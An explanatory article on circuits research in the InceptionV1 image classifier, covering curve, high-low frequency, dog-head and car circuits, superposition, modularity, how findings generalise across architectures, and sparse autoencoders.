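# Circuits in convolutional image classifiers: how modular the networks are and whether the findings hold in other architectures

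## Image classifiers, features and circuits

Circuits research tries to explain a neural network by working out what its parts compute and how the connections between them produce the result. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training. Between 2020 and 2021, a group led by researchers at OpenAI studied one image classifier, InceptionV1, neuron by neuron. They reported that its parts were often understandable, that the weights joined those parts into small, readable algorithms, and that similar parts seemed to appear in other networks. Researchers still disagree about how far these claims hold, both for InceptionV1 and for other kinds of networks, partly because people on both sides use words like "modular" and "generalises" to mean several different things.

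### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed list of categories. In a convolutional classifier the picture enters as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A filter is a small block of weights, say 7 by 7 by 3, that fits over one patch of the picture. The network multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant. If the total is negative, a step named ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces it with zero. Then the filter moves along and the sum starts again:

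$$a_k(x,y)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{i,j,c} w_k[i,j,c]\cdot \text{in}[x+i,\,y+j,\,c]\Big)$$

Here $a_k(x,y)$ is the activation of filter $k$ at position $(x,y)$, $b_k$ is the constant, and $c$ runs over the input grids.

A channel is the full grid of activations from one filter. The filter uses the same weights at every position, so a channel is in effect one pattern detector applied across the whole image. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an early article in this line of work, uses "neuron" to mean a channel at a single position, but the circuits literature mostly uses it to mean the whole channel.

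The channels of one layer become the input grids of the next, so later filters respond to combinations of the patterns that earlier filters detected. Between some layers, a pooling step shrinks the grid by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Near the end, the network averages each channel over all positions, and a last layer of weights turns the averages into one number per category, called a logit, which represents the evidence for that category. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities. In training, a program runs labelled pictures through the network and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error, without anyone specifying what the filters in the middle should detect.

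### InceptionV1, residual networks and transformers

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced InceptionV1, under the name GoogLeNet, in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, in 1,000 categories, and won that year's ImageNet classification contest. The winning entry averaged the predictions of seven networks over 144 crops of each picture, and its top five guesses left out the correct label 6.67% of the time. A single network with a single crop, which is closer to what circuits researchers study, had a top-five error rate of 10.07%.

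The network takes a 224×224-pixel image and has 22 layers with weights. A few ordinary convolutions are followed by nine blocks, which the circuits literature labels mixed3a, mixed3b, mixed4a and so on through mixed5b. Each block sends its input down four parallel branches. One applies 1×1 filters, which mix channels at a single position. Another applies 3×3 filters, another 5×5 filters, and the last pools first and then applies 1×1 filters. In the 3×3 and 5×5 branches, a layer of 1×1 filters that takes little compute first reduces the number of channels. The block then stacks the four outputs, which in mixed3a have 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for a total of 256. Mixed5b outputs 1,024 channels on a grid 7 positions wide. Distill, the online journal that published the circuits articles, put the total at around 10,000 neurons, which is a lot but few enough for a group to study one at a time.

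*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) describes residual networks, which have shortcuts that carry a block's input around its layers and add it to their output. Each block computes $y = F(x) + x$, where $x$ is the input and $F$ is a few layers of weights, so the layers compute a change to the input. The shortcut has no weights unless the number of channels changes, in which case a linear projection matches the sizes. Shortcuts make circuits harder to trace because they can carry a feature past several blocks, whereas in InceptionV1 a feature reaches a distant layer only through the layers in between.

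Current language models use the transformer design, as do some image models, which take patches of a picture in place of words. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the computation as a running sum. The network splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each a list of numbers. Every layer reads from that list and adds its result to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers contain several attention heads, each of which moves information from one token's position to another's. They alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which work on each token separately and contain neurons much like those of an image classifier. A final set of weights turns the stream into a logit, or score, for every possible next token.

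### Features, directions and circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), the essay that opened the circuits series, defines a feature as a scalar function of the input, meaning one number that depends on the picture. A meaningful feature tracks a property that a person can describe, such as a curve or a floppy ear. If a layer has $d$ neurons, its activations at one position form a point in a $d$-dimensional space, and a feature corresponds to a direction in that space, meaning a weighted combination of neurons. A single neuron is the simplest direction. When several features are present, their contributions add up to $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2 + \dots$, where $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is how strongly it is present.

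The definition of a feature is not settled. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, considered three options. The first, "any function of the input", includes arbitrary mixtures such as cat-plus-car. The second, "a property that humans understand", excludes regularities that a network has learned but nobody has yet recognised. They leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Defining features as directions may not cover every case either, because some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line, according to *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026).

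Any direction might carry a feature, but neurons are a reasonable place to start because ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which somewhat favors features that line up with the neuron axes. The residual stream of a transformer has no such special axes. One could rotate it, adjust the surrounding weights to match, and have the same model, so there is no reason to expect an individual coordinate to be meaningful. Even in image classifiers, *Feature Visualization* found that random directions often seemed interpretable, though less often than neurons did. Claims about the interpretability of neurons therefore need the rate for random directions as a baseline.

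Researchers have two main ways to find out what a neuron responds to. They can collect the dataset images that activate it most, or use feature visualisation, in which a program optimises an image, usually starting from random noise, until it strongly activates the neuron. To find out what the neuron contributes, they can use ablation, which means removing or silencing it and seeing what changes.

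A circuit is a part of the network consisting of features and the weights between them. In a convolutional layer, each connection between two features is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position, so it carries spatial information. Olah and colleagues describe a car detector with excitatory weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of the grid and from car-window detectors at the top. Where a branch has a 1×1 convolution that reduces the number of channels before its larger filters, they multiply the two sets of weights together and ignore the ReLU in between, so the weights they display for those branches only approximate what the network computes.

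### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 55 of layer mixed4e, or 4e:55, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues found no property that these share. Images optimised to activate the neuron show whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things. *Feature Visualization* had described the same neuron in 2017 as responding to cats, foxes and cars, so even the list of its meanings depends somewhat on who compiles it. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Such neurons are a serious obstacle to interpreting weights. If two neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them covers 25 possible relations between meanings, and the weight alone does not show which of them the network uses.

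One explanation is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons by spreading each feature over several. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles, but the number of directions *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. The drawback is interference, since each active feature also produces a weak signal for others. If features are sparse, meaning rarely present, they seldom interfere, and ReLU can remove much of the weak signal. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

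InceptionV1 appears to contain an example of superposition. The car detector is in layer mixed4c, and in the next layer the car feature is spread over neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two rarely appear in the same picture.

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes polysemanticity, which is observed in individual neurons, from superposition, which is one possible cause. A network that represents more features than it has neurons must have some polysemantic neurons. But *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) cites a mathematical result by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 therefore does not by itself show that InceptionV1 had fewer neurons than features.

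### The three claims of "Zoom In"

Olah and colleagues published their essay in March 2020 and built it around three claims:

1. Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks, and they correspond to directions.
2. Weights connect features into circuits.
3. Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. This is the universality claim.

"Zoom In" includes in its first two claims that people can rigorously study and understand features and circuits. It calls all three of its claims speculative and compares them to three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's last claim, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Distill also told readers to treat the series as early-stage exploratory research.

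Olah and colleagues' initial evidence was stronger for some claims than for others. They gave seven separate arguments for curve detectors, the neurons they had studied most closely. Their evidence for universality, which they called anecdotal, was a couple of low-level features that recurred in several networks. They thought the programme could continue even if universality, their third claim, proved false, though it would then be a study of particular networks.

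### Two senses of modularity

Whether a network divides into modules is a separate question from whether its features make sense. *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) distinguishes structural from functional modularity. A network is structurally modular if its neurons fall into groups with dense or strong connections within them and sparse or weak connections between them. This depends only on the weights, so one can look for such groups without running the network. A network is functionally modular to the degree that separate parts do separate, identifiable jobs. The classic test is double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain injuries. Damage to part A impairs one job and spares another, and damage to part B does the reverse.

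Structural modularity does not prove that a network's modules specialise in function. In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) joined two modules of 25 neurons and gave each its own handwritten digit to recognise. The correct answer also depended on whether the two digits had the same parity, so the modules needed to exchange roughly one bit. Béna and Goodman then varied $p$, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that existed. A standard measure of structural modularity, $Q=\frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$, reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the modules are not connected. Even with $Q$ above 0.4, which means fewer than about one in nine of the possible connections existed, the modules specialised only weakly. Specialisation rose sharply only close to the maximum. Because this is a toy network, the result cannot show how often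 structural modularity occurs without functional specialisation in real classifiers.

In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) complicate the functional sense of modularity. They trained recurrent networks (networks that process a sequence step by step) on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of the tasks by ablation. In networks with the smooth activation function tanh, silencing selected neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00, while silencing subspaces, which are sets of directions that cut across the neurons, gave 0.37 to 0.47. The two tasks were separable even though no group of neurons was dedicated to either one. However, Saha and colleagues chose the pair of tasks in advance and trained the decomposition to separate them, so the method tests a proposed division rather than discovering one. For image models they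 relied on a weaker test, whether pictures with the same content, or the same style, lay close together in the matching subspace.

### What "the finding generalises" can mean

Findings about one network, such as how InceptionV1 detects curves, can carry over to another in four ways. The other network may have the same *feature*, a curve detector. It may also have the same *wiring*, with the detector built from the same earlier features by the same arrangement of weights. A network that doesn't detect curves, such as a language model, may still share an abstract pattern, or *circuit motif*. One motif in InceptionV1 is to process two cases separately, such as dog heads facing left and right, and then merge them. Even if none of these recurs, the *method* of interpreting weights and testing the interpretation may still work.

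Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. Even the first is hard to establish, because two neurons in different networks can be highly correlated without detecting the same thing. For example, Olah and colleagues note that one might detect fur texture and the other whole dog bodies. As a standard of proof, they propose characterising several features closely enough to rule out such false matches, finding those features in many models, and then checking that the same weight structure connects them in each.

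Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes five ways components in two models might match: function, position, when they appear in training, relations to other components, and region of weight space. He tracked attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token in Pythia, a small language model, across nine training runs at each of four sizes. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, around 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied considerably more. He measured only where the heads attended, which doesn't prove what they do.

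These questions matter in practice to people who want to check AI systems. Testing covers only the inputs that someone thought to try, and developers and users keep discovering unexpected capabilities in models years after training, as Elhage and colleagues point out in their 2021 work on transformers. They hoped that reverse-engineering could explain known safety problems and perhaps anticipate new ones. If features and wiring recur, inspectors could build a catalogue and reuse it on each new model, but if only the method carries over, they must repeat the labour every time, on systems far larger than InceptionV1. Modularity also affects the amount of labour, because an inspector can examine or remove one part of a network on its own only if the rest does not share its function.

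## Case studies: reading circuits from the weights of InceptionV1

The evidence for circuits in InceptionV1 comes mostly from a few worked examples: ten neurons that detect curves, fifteen that detect a change from fine to coarse detail, a group of dog-head detectors and a car feature. In the talk slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) divided the work into two steps, correctly understanding the neurons and then understanding the weights that connect them. The neurons come first because a weight can't be interpreted without knowing what the neurons it connects detect.

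### Reading a weight by hand

In a 5×5 convolution, the connection between an earlier neuron and a later one is a 5×5 grid of weights. Where a weight is positive, the earlier neuron excites the later one by firing at that position, and where it is negative, the earlier neuron inhibits it. Take an invented grid in which five cells form an arch:

$$\begin{pmatrix}-0.2&-0.2&1&-0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&1&-0.2&1&-0.2\\1&-0.2&-0.2&-0.2&1\\-0.2&-0.2&-0.2&-0.2&-0.2\\-0.2&-0.2&-0.2&-0.2&-0.2\end{pmatrix}$$

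If the earlier neuron has an activation of 1 at the five arch cells and 0 elsewhere, the score is 5. If it fires along the second row instead, only two of the five active cells are in the arch, so the score is 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. If it fires at all 25 positions, as it might on an even texture, the score is 5 − 4 = 1. With a constant of −2 added, ReLU outputs 3 for the arch and 0 for the row and the texture. The later neuron therefore detects arches of whatever the earlier neuron detects, such as green arches if the earlier neuron detects green.

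Many of the neurons in the case studies, including the curve detectors, are in the branches that have a layer of 1×1 filters in front of the larger ones. There an earlier neuron $c$ reaches a later neuron $k$ through several intermediate channels $m$, and the multiplied-out grid for the pair adds up the routes:

$$W_{k,c}[i,j]=\sum_m v_{k,m}[i,j]\;u_{m,c}$$

Here $u_{m,c}$ is the 1×1 weight from $c$ to $m$, and $v_{k,m}[i,j]$ is the 5×5 weight from $m$ to $k$ at position $(i,j)$. This grid ignores the ReLU on the intermediate channels, so it is exact only while all of them stay above zero. Suppose one of them has a value of −2 before the ReLU and connects to the later neuron with a weight of −0.5. The ReLU turns the −2 into 0, so the channel contributes nothing in the network, but multiplying out the weights gives a false excitation of +1.

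Olah and colleagues gave the weight connecting two features as $n_1Wn_2^{\top}$ when the features are directions rather than single neurons. Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ list how much of each neuron the two directions contain, and $W$ holds the weights between the layers. If a feature is half of neuron A and half of neuron B, and these connect to a later neuron with weights of 2 and 4, the feature connects to that neuron with a weight of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3. A convolutional layer has one such sum for every position in the grid.

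### What the curve neurons respond to

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, spent months studying ten neurons in layer mixed3b. They chose curves partly because researchers disagree about what neurons can detect. Most accept that networks contain edge detectors, but many doubt that neurons detect things like eyes or cars, and a curve is only slightly more complex than an edge. Curves are also easy to draw artificially, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels to trace every connection back to the input.

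The ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. Cammarata and colleagues claimed that curves themselves cause the neurons to fire, rather than something that accompanies curves; that the neurons respond to many kinds of curve; that they have no meaningful second function; and that together they cover all orientations.

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that some neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves, and four of them do not rely on the network's weights. One of these four is based on feature visualisation. Every image they optimised to activate a curve neuron showed curves, even when they added a term that rewarded variety. This is good evidence that curves cause the neuron to fire, since the optimisation changes pixels only to make it fire more. However, it shows only what activates the neuron most strongly, and the neuron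 rarely fires that strongly.

Another argument used images from the dataset. Because some of the work was manual, the researchers focused on one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. The images that activate it most have curves close to its preferred orientation. Those that activate it weakly have flawed curves, such as ones that are too flat or slightly turned, and those that inhibit it most have curves more than 45 degrees from the preferred orientation. Many of the images that activate it most show clocks, so someone who looked only at those might have called it a clock detector.

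Cammarata then labelled over 800 pictures by hand, without seeing the activations, as curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves or unrelated images. The labels separated cleanly by activation, but strong activations are too rare to see on a plot of how often each level occurs. On that plot, the neuron fired weakly or not at all for most of the pictures counted as curves. The researchers attributed this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of clear curves. For the same reason, they gave no precision-recall curve, the usual way to show how many of a detector's hits are correct and how many targets it finds.

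Instead they multiplied each activation level by how often it occurs, so that an activation of 1,000 in one case out of 5,000 counts as much as an activation of 20 in one case out of 100. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's output. They attributed the rest to labelling errors or to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. As evidence, they used drawings of the earlier features that had made the neuron fire on each picture, which often revealed faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But the neuron takes its input largely from line and curve detectors, so such a drawing would probably contain pieces of a curve even when the neuron had misfired. The 55% also depends on one person's labels for one neuron.

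The researchers also tested the neurons on artificial curves, whose orientation and radius they could set exactly. Some simple drawings activated the neurons up to 24 standard deviations above their average on the dataset. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. The neurons responded somewhat to straight edges and angles, and more strongly as the researchers rounded an angle into an arc. Barely visible changes in orientation or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neurons' general behaviour better than their response to any particular picture.

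In the joint tuning test, the researchers rotated images that activated one curve neuron. As that neuron stopped firing, the neuron for the next orientation started. This is evidence that the ten neurons detect the same curve at different orientations, and it is harder to explain another way than a match between one neuron and one label.

The ten neurons cover orientations unevenly, leaving two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers attributed this partly to "double curve" neurons, which respond to two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later reported more curve detectors in the gaps, found using sparse autoencoders. These are small added networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) treats orientation as one continuous loop that a single block of learned features can cover.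 In this view, the ten neurons are real curve detectors, but they coarsely sample a feature that no single neuron contains.

InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four consecutive layers: conv2d2, mixed3a, mixed3b and mixed4a. Those in conv2d2 and mixed3a also respond weakly to curves rotated by 180 degrees, but those in mixed3b do not. Neuron 4a:406, in mixed4a, looks like an upward-facing curve detector with odd responses at two other angles, but its dataset examples show the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant. Cammarata and colleagues preferred to call it a tilted-circle detector and used it as an example of how subjective interpretation can be.

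They also left one regular behaviour unexplained. Curve neurons respond slightly more when short lines stick out at right angles from the curve, an effect the researchers called combing. It may arise because such lines are common around curves, as with wheel spokes and clock markings, or because it helps the network detect fur. It could also be a by-product of a convenient way to wire a curve detector. The researchers did not favour any of these explanations.

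### How the weights build a curve detector

The remaining three arguments are based on the weights and concern how the network builds the curve detectors, how later layers use them, and whether a person can rebuild them.

The main inputs to a curve detector in mixed3b are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from the layer before. Olah and colleagues looked first at pairs of earlier and later curve detectors with the same orientation. The weights between them form a curve of positive values surrounded by small negative or zero values, like the arch in the invented grid. At each point along its preferred curve, the later neuron adds up evidence that a smaller piece of curve runs in the right direction.

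The pattern reverses between detectors with opposing orientations, so an early detector inhibits the later one at every point along the curve. This helps to explain why the strongest negative activations came from curves facing the wrong way. When two detectors have slightly different orientations, the positive weights are often larger on the side of the curve where their orientations match better. The whole pattern of weights also rotates with the detectors' orientation across the family. A chance resemblance between a few weights and a curve would be unlikely to pass all of these checks.

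The same kind of step occurs earlier in the network. According to Rohin Shah's summary in the Alignment Newsletter, *Curve Circuits* (the thread's article on this wiring) traces curve detectors back to Gabor filters, which respond to stripes or edges of a particular width and direction. The Gabor filters feed rough line detectors, which feed better line detectors and early curve detectors, and these feed the full curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights lie along the shape that the later neuron detects.

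In the following layers, curve detectors feed neurons for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, with weights arranged as one would expect. This is weaker evidence, since almost any feature that often appears near curves would also be useful to a circle detector. But it does make curve detection less likely to be an accident that the rest of the network doesn't use.

Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything else makes the neurons fire, but they said they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Many small weights can add up to a large effect, so inspecting the biggest ones cannot rule out a second function. They concluded only that any other stimulus must be rare or must activate the neurons weakly.

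### The hand-written replacement

An explanation can fit a set of weights and still be wrong, so the curve group tested theirs by trying to write the weights themselves. One member did this without looking at the original network, following only the group's account of the algorithm. Olah described the result as hundreds of neurons over five layers, with a small Python program filling in the weights. Shah gave its size as around 50,000 parameters.

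*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the two networks by giving both the same artificial curves and measuring how the neurons activated. It reported that the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones" across a range of radii and orientations. Olah and colleagues had earlier written that the handmade weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors. Neither phrase gives a percentage of behaviour explained.

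Writing the curve detectors' weights by hand is still the strongest test in the case studies, because someone who misunderstood which lines feed which curves, or had the signs of the inhibitory weights wrong, would have produced neurons with visibly different responses. It also tests the whole chain from pixels to curves, whereas a diagram of weights usually covers one step. Shah called it a powerful validation that at least the person who wrote the weights understood the curve detectors.

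Two different sets of weights can respond in nearly the same way to the same drawings, so the success of the handmade curve detectors does not show that InceptionV1 uses exactly the same method. Shah noted that the handmade version, unlike the original, was not robust to colours and textures. The account therefore captured the geometry of curve detection but missed some of what lets the natural neurons work on photographs. Part of the missing behaviour may come from the small weights that nobody explained.

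### High-low frequency detectors

Circuit analysis would be of limited use if it found only features as obvious as curves. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that the circuits group had not expected. Each responds when one side of its patch of the image has high-frequency detail (a pattern that changes over short distances) and the other side has low-frequency detail. A typical case is a hummingbird's head feathers in focus against a blurred background.

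The researchers tested behaviour much as they had for curves. Optimised images always showed the contrast in frequency. The researchers also drew patterns with two frequencies side by side, varying the orientation and the ratio between the frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of orientations, and together the family covered all of them. The neurons often fire at the edges of objects, but they also fire where an MP3 player's brushed metal meets its shiny screen. The researchers therefore distinguished them from boundary detectors, which respond to an object's edge whatever cue reveals it.

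The network could have built such a neuron in at least two ways. It might have combined earlier neurons that already responded to a texture contrast in a particular direction, or it might have placed non-directional detectors for fine and coarse texture side by side. The neuron's behaviour is consistent with both, so the researchers examined the weights.

The strongest weights from the earlier layer conv2d2 fell into two clusters. For one detector, for instance, some earlier neurons excite it on the left and inhibit it on the right, and the others do the opposite. The same two clusters served all the high-low detectors, only in different spatial arrangements. To check this, the researchers used non-negative matrix factorisation, which here rewrites a large table of weights as two ingredients and a map of where each one goes:

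$$W_k[i,j,c]\approx s_{k,H}[i,j]\,h_H[c]+s_{k,L}[i,j]\,h_L[c]$$

The lists $h_H$ and $h_L$ give the amount of each earlier neuron $c$ in the two ingredients, and cannot be negative. The maps $s_{k,H}$ and $s_{k,L}$ show where each ingredient excites or inhibits detector $k$. The method returns as many ingredients as one asks for, so finding two is little evidence by itself. Test patterns drawn for the two ingredients showed that one responded to high frequencies and the other to low frequencies, and that both mostly ignored orientation. The two maps had nearly opposite signs, so where one ingredient excited the detector, the other generally inhibited it. The detector's direction therefore comes from the spatial arrangement of the ingredients rather than from the ingredients themselves.

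The design of InceptionV1 may partly explain this neat result. The 1×1 filters between the two layers already force the connections through a small number of channels, much as the factorisation does. The researchers raised this concern, but reported finding similar components in other networks without such a bottleneck. One earlier neuron in InceptionV1, conv2d2 181, also complicated the account, because it already detects a texture contrast and could have supplied a direction ready-made. However, its weights to one of the detectors didn't fit that role, and it seemed to act as another source of high-frequency evidence.

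The next layer, mixed3b, uses the detectors most often to find the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the largest combined weights from the high-low family, eight take part in some kind of boundary detection and the other twelve detect different things. A detector for vertical boundaries, mixed3b 345, receives strong excitation from high-low neurons that respond across a vertical line, whichever side has the fine detail. It combines this with edges and colour contrasts. Inhibition from a high-low neuron can also help by signalling that a region ought to continue without a break.

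### Dog heads facing left and right

ImageNet has about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many neurons for parts of dogs. These neurons are harder to label. Olah gave the example of neuron 4b:409, which pictures of dog heads activate. The same pictures would also activate a neuron that detected snouts, or a kind of fur found only on heads. Feature visualisation produced an image with eyes, snout and fur in roughly the right arrangement, which suggests that the neuron detects the whole head.

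Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that detects dog heads across four layers. Three of those layers contain two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Neurons in a later layer take input from both pathways and respond to heads facing either way.

The spatial weights support this reading. A neuron that detects a head joined to a neck has excitatory weights from the head detector only on the side where the head should be. At the merging step, the regions of excitation for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts can meet at the same point.

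The two separate pathways are evidence that these neurons do not simply respond to eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement. A neuron that did so would also respond whichever way the dog faced, and researchers who doubt that networks detect whole objects would expect something like it. But Olah and colleagues also noted routes by which parts of heads influence the later neurons without passing through either pathway, so the weights alone do not show how much those neurons depend on the two pathways.

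Editing the network is a more direct test. Olah reported that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector made the network misclassify animals facing right, as expected from the circuit. A double dissociation would also require that the network still classify left-facing animals correctly after this edit, and that removing the left-facing detector make it misclassify left-facing animals but not right-facing ones.

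### A car feature stored in dog neurons

Olah and colleagues' diagram of the car circuit ends with a neuron in mixed4c that detects only cars. The next layer, where the network spreads the car feature across dog neurons, is more important for the method.

For example, suppose neuron A responds to one breed of dog, neuron B responds to another, and both respond to cars, always at a strength of 1. A later neuron that adds A and B and subtracts 1 outputs 1 for a car and 0 for a dog of either breed, so the two neurons represent three features. This fails when both breeds appear at the same place in the picture, because the later neuron outputs 1 even though no car is there.

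Olah and colleagues argued that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate", because in the real example the network first separated cars from dogs, in a neuron that detected only cars, and then mixed them again. A neuron that responded to both might have been a sign of an unfinished computation if the network had not already separated them. Mixing them probably saves neurons for other features.

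The order of events suggests that the mixing was avoidable. The explanation that it saves space is less certain, because it is a guess about why training produced these weights. One test would be to train similar networks with more neurons in that layer and see whether the mixing declines. Whatever its cause, the mixing makes circuits harder to read by hand, because a diagram that names each neuron in that layer after its main meaning would label these neurons "dog" and omit the car meaning.

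### Recurring patterns

Olah and colleagues took the term "circuit motif" from biology, and thought that studying motifs might in the long run matter more than studying individual circuits. Three motifs appear in these cases: equivariance, union over cases and superposition.

Equivariance means that a family of neurons detects the same thing under a regular change, such as rotation, and that the weights change correspondingly. The group covered it in a separate article, *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (2020). Convolution builds in one form of it by applying the same filter at every position, but the network has to learn the rotated copies during training. Reflected copies also occur, as in the two dog-head pathways.

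Shah's summary distinguishes three kinds of circuit by whether the input features, the output features or both form a family of rotated or mirrored versions of one feature. High-low frequency detectors form such a family, but their two kinds of input have no orientation. Full curve detectors form a rotated family, and their inputs also come from rotated families. In the dog circuit, the inputs are a mirrored pair, and the neurons they feed respond regardless of direction.

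Because of equivariance, someone who understands one curve detector can understand the others as rotated versions of it, and the same is true of many of the neurons that feed into them. Shah estimated that this reduces the amount to understand in the curve circuit by a factor of about 50. It is probably one reason a person could write 50,000 parameters by hand. Shah also wondered whether equivariance was common to most networks or specific to vision. Objects in photographs appear at many angles, but text has no obvious equivalent of rotation, so equivariance may not simplify a network trained on text as much.

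The dog-head circuit detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately and then merges them, a pattern called union over cases. The boundary detectors similarly accept high-low neurons of either polarity. A neuron that merges cases responds to pictures that look different, as a polysemantic neuron does, but the pictures share a meaning. This distinction depends on a person's judgement that a left-facing and a right-facing dog are the same kind of thing while a cat and a car are not. Inspecting the weights helps, because in a true union two related pathways visibly join.

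Unlike equivariance, which simplifies the analysis of circuits, superposition makes it harder because the neuron is the wrong unit for part of a layer. The formula $n_1Wn_2^{\top}$ helps only if researchers already know which combinations of neurons to use.

### How much of the network the method covered

Olah said in a talk that by 2020 the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with around 80% coverage in early vision, the first five layers, which contain 1,056 neurons. If both figures count neurons by the same standard, about 850 of the 3,000 were in those layers, and the group understood only about a quarter of the neurons elsewhere. The group judged its understanding by its own standard, and it spent months on the ten curve neurons but only a few minutes on many others. In the same talk, Olah said that nobody yet understood any non-trivial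 neural network.

The steep drop after the early layers is consistent with the problem of superposition. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) notes that polysemantic neurons limited the original method in later layers. Some of the practical tests also become harder there. Curves are easy to draw at any angle, but for dog heads the researchers had to consider rendering a 3D model. Olah and colleagues expected to rely mainly on arguments from weights in those layers, since these stay easy to apply. However, such arguments work well only when each neuron has one meaning.

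The researchers also chose which cases to publish. Curves were easy to draw and close to the input, and the researchers found the dog and car circuits interesting. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for finding out whether readable circuits exist, since one well-tested example is enough, but it doesn't show how many circuits are readable. Estimating that would require picking neurons at random, trying to explain each one, and counting the failures. The coverage figures come closest to such a count, but they concern neurons, and one can know what a neuron detects without knowing how the weights produce it. Olah and colleagues' own test of understanding was whether someone could predict what would change after an edit to the weights. Of the four case studies, the curve circuit came closest to meeting this test, through the handmade replacement. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual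 replacement model* (2025) reported a similar route from lines to curves in a vision transformer, which suggests that the curve circuit is not peculiar to InceptionV1.

The car diagram displays three grids of weights, for windows, wheels and car bodies, and leaves out everything else that feeds the neuron. It explains the car neuron partly through wheel detectors but doesn't explain the wheel detectors themselves. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) raises the questions of what justifies the diagram's choice of connections and how closely the neuron's activations would match the original if only those connections remained. Answering the second question requires a test that most of the other circuits also lacked, which is to remove the omitted connections, run the network on many pictures and measure how much the activations change.

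## Automated methods for finding circuits in image models

Reading circuits by hand was unreliable because many neurons respond to several different features and a person decided which connections to include. Researchers have since automated parts of both finding features and choosing connections. Sparse autoencoders search for features spread over several neurons, while pruning and patching methods select connections by measuring what each one contributes. Pruning and patching also let researchers run the selected part of a network without the rest.

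### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder works on one layer of a finished network. It receives the activations at one position, a list of numbers $x$, and its encoder computes how strongly each feature in a dictionary is present:

$$f_i(x)=\max(0,\;e_i\cdot x+c_i)$$

The decoder then rebuilds the activations as well as it can by adding up the directions of the active features:

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

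Training sets the encoder weights $e_i$, the directions $d_i$ and the constants $c_i$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i\rVert$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature activity, which favours dictionaries that need few active features at a time. The penalty includes the length of $d_i$ because training could otherwise lower it without changing the reconstruction, by making $f_i$ smaller and $d_i$ longer. The researcher chooses $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is zero, the autoencoder can copy the neurons, and if it is too high, the autoencoder loses weak features and reconstructs badly.

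The penalty can split a polysemantic neuron, as an invented example shows. Suppose a left-facing curve produces the activations (1, 0, 1) in three neurons and a right-facing curve produces (0, 1, 1), so the third neuron responds to both. A dictionary that lists the three neurons separately and one that has a direction for each curve can both reconstruct either picture perfectly, but the total activity is 2 with the first and only √2 (about 1.41) with the second. The penalty therefore favours the dictionary of curves, in which the third neuron is no longer a separate feature.

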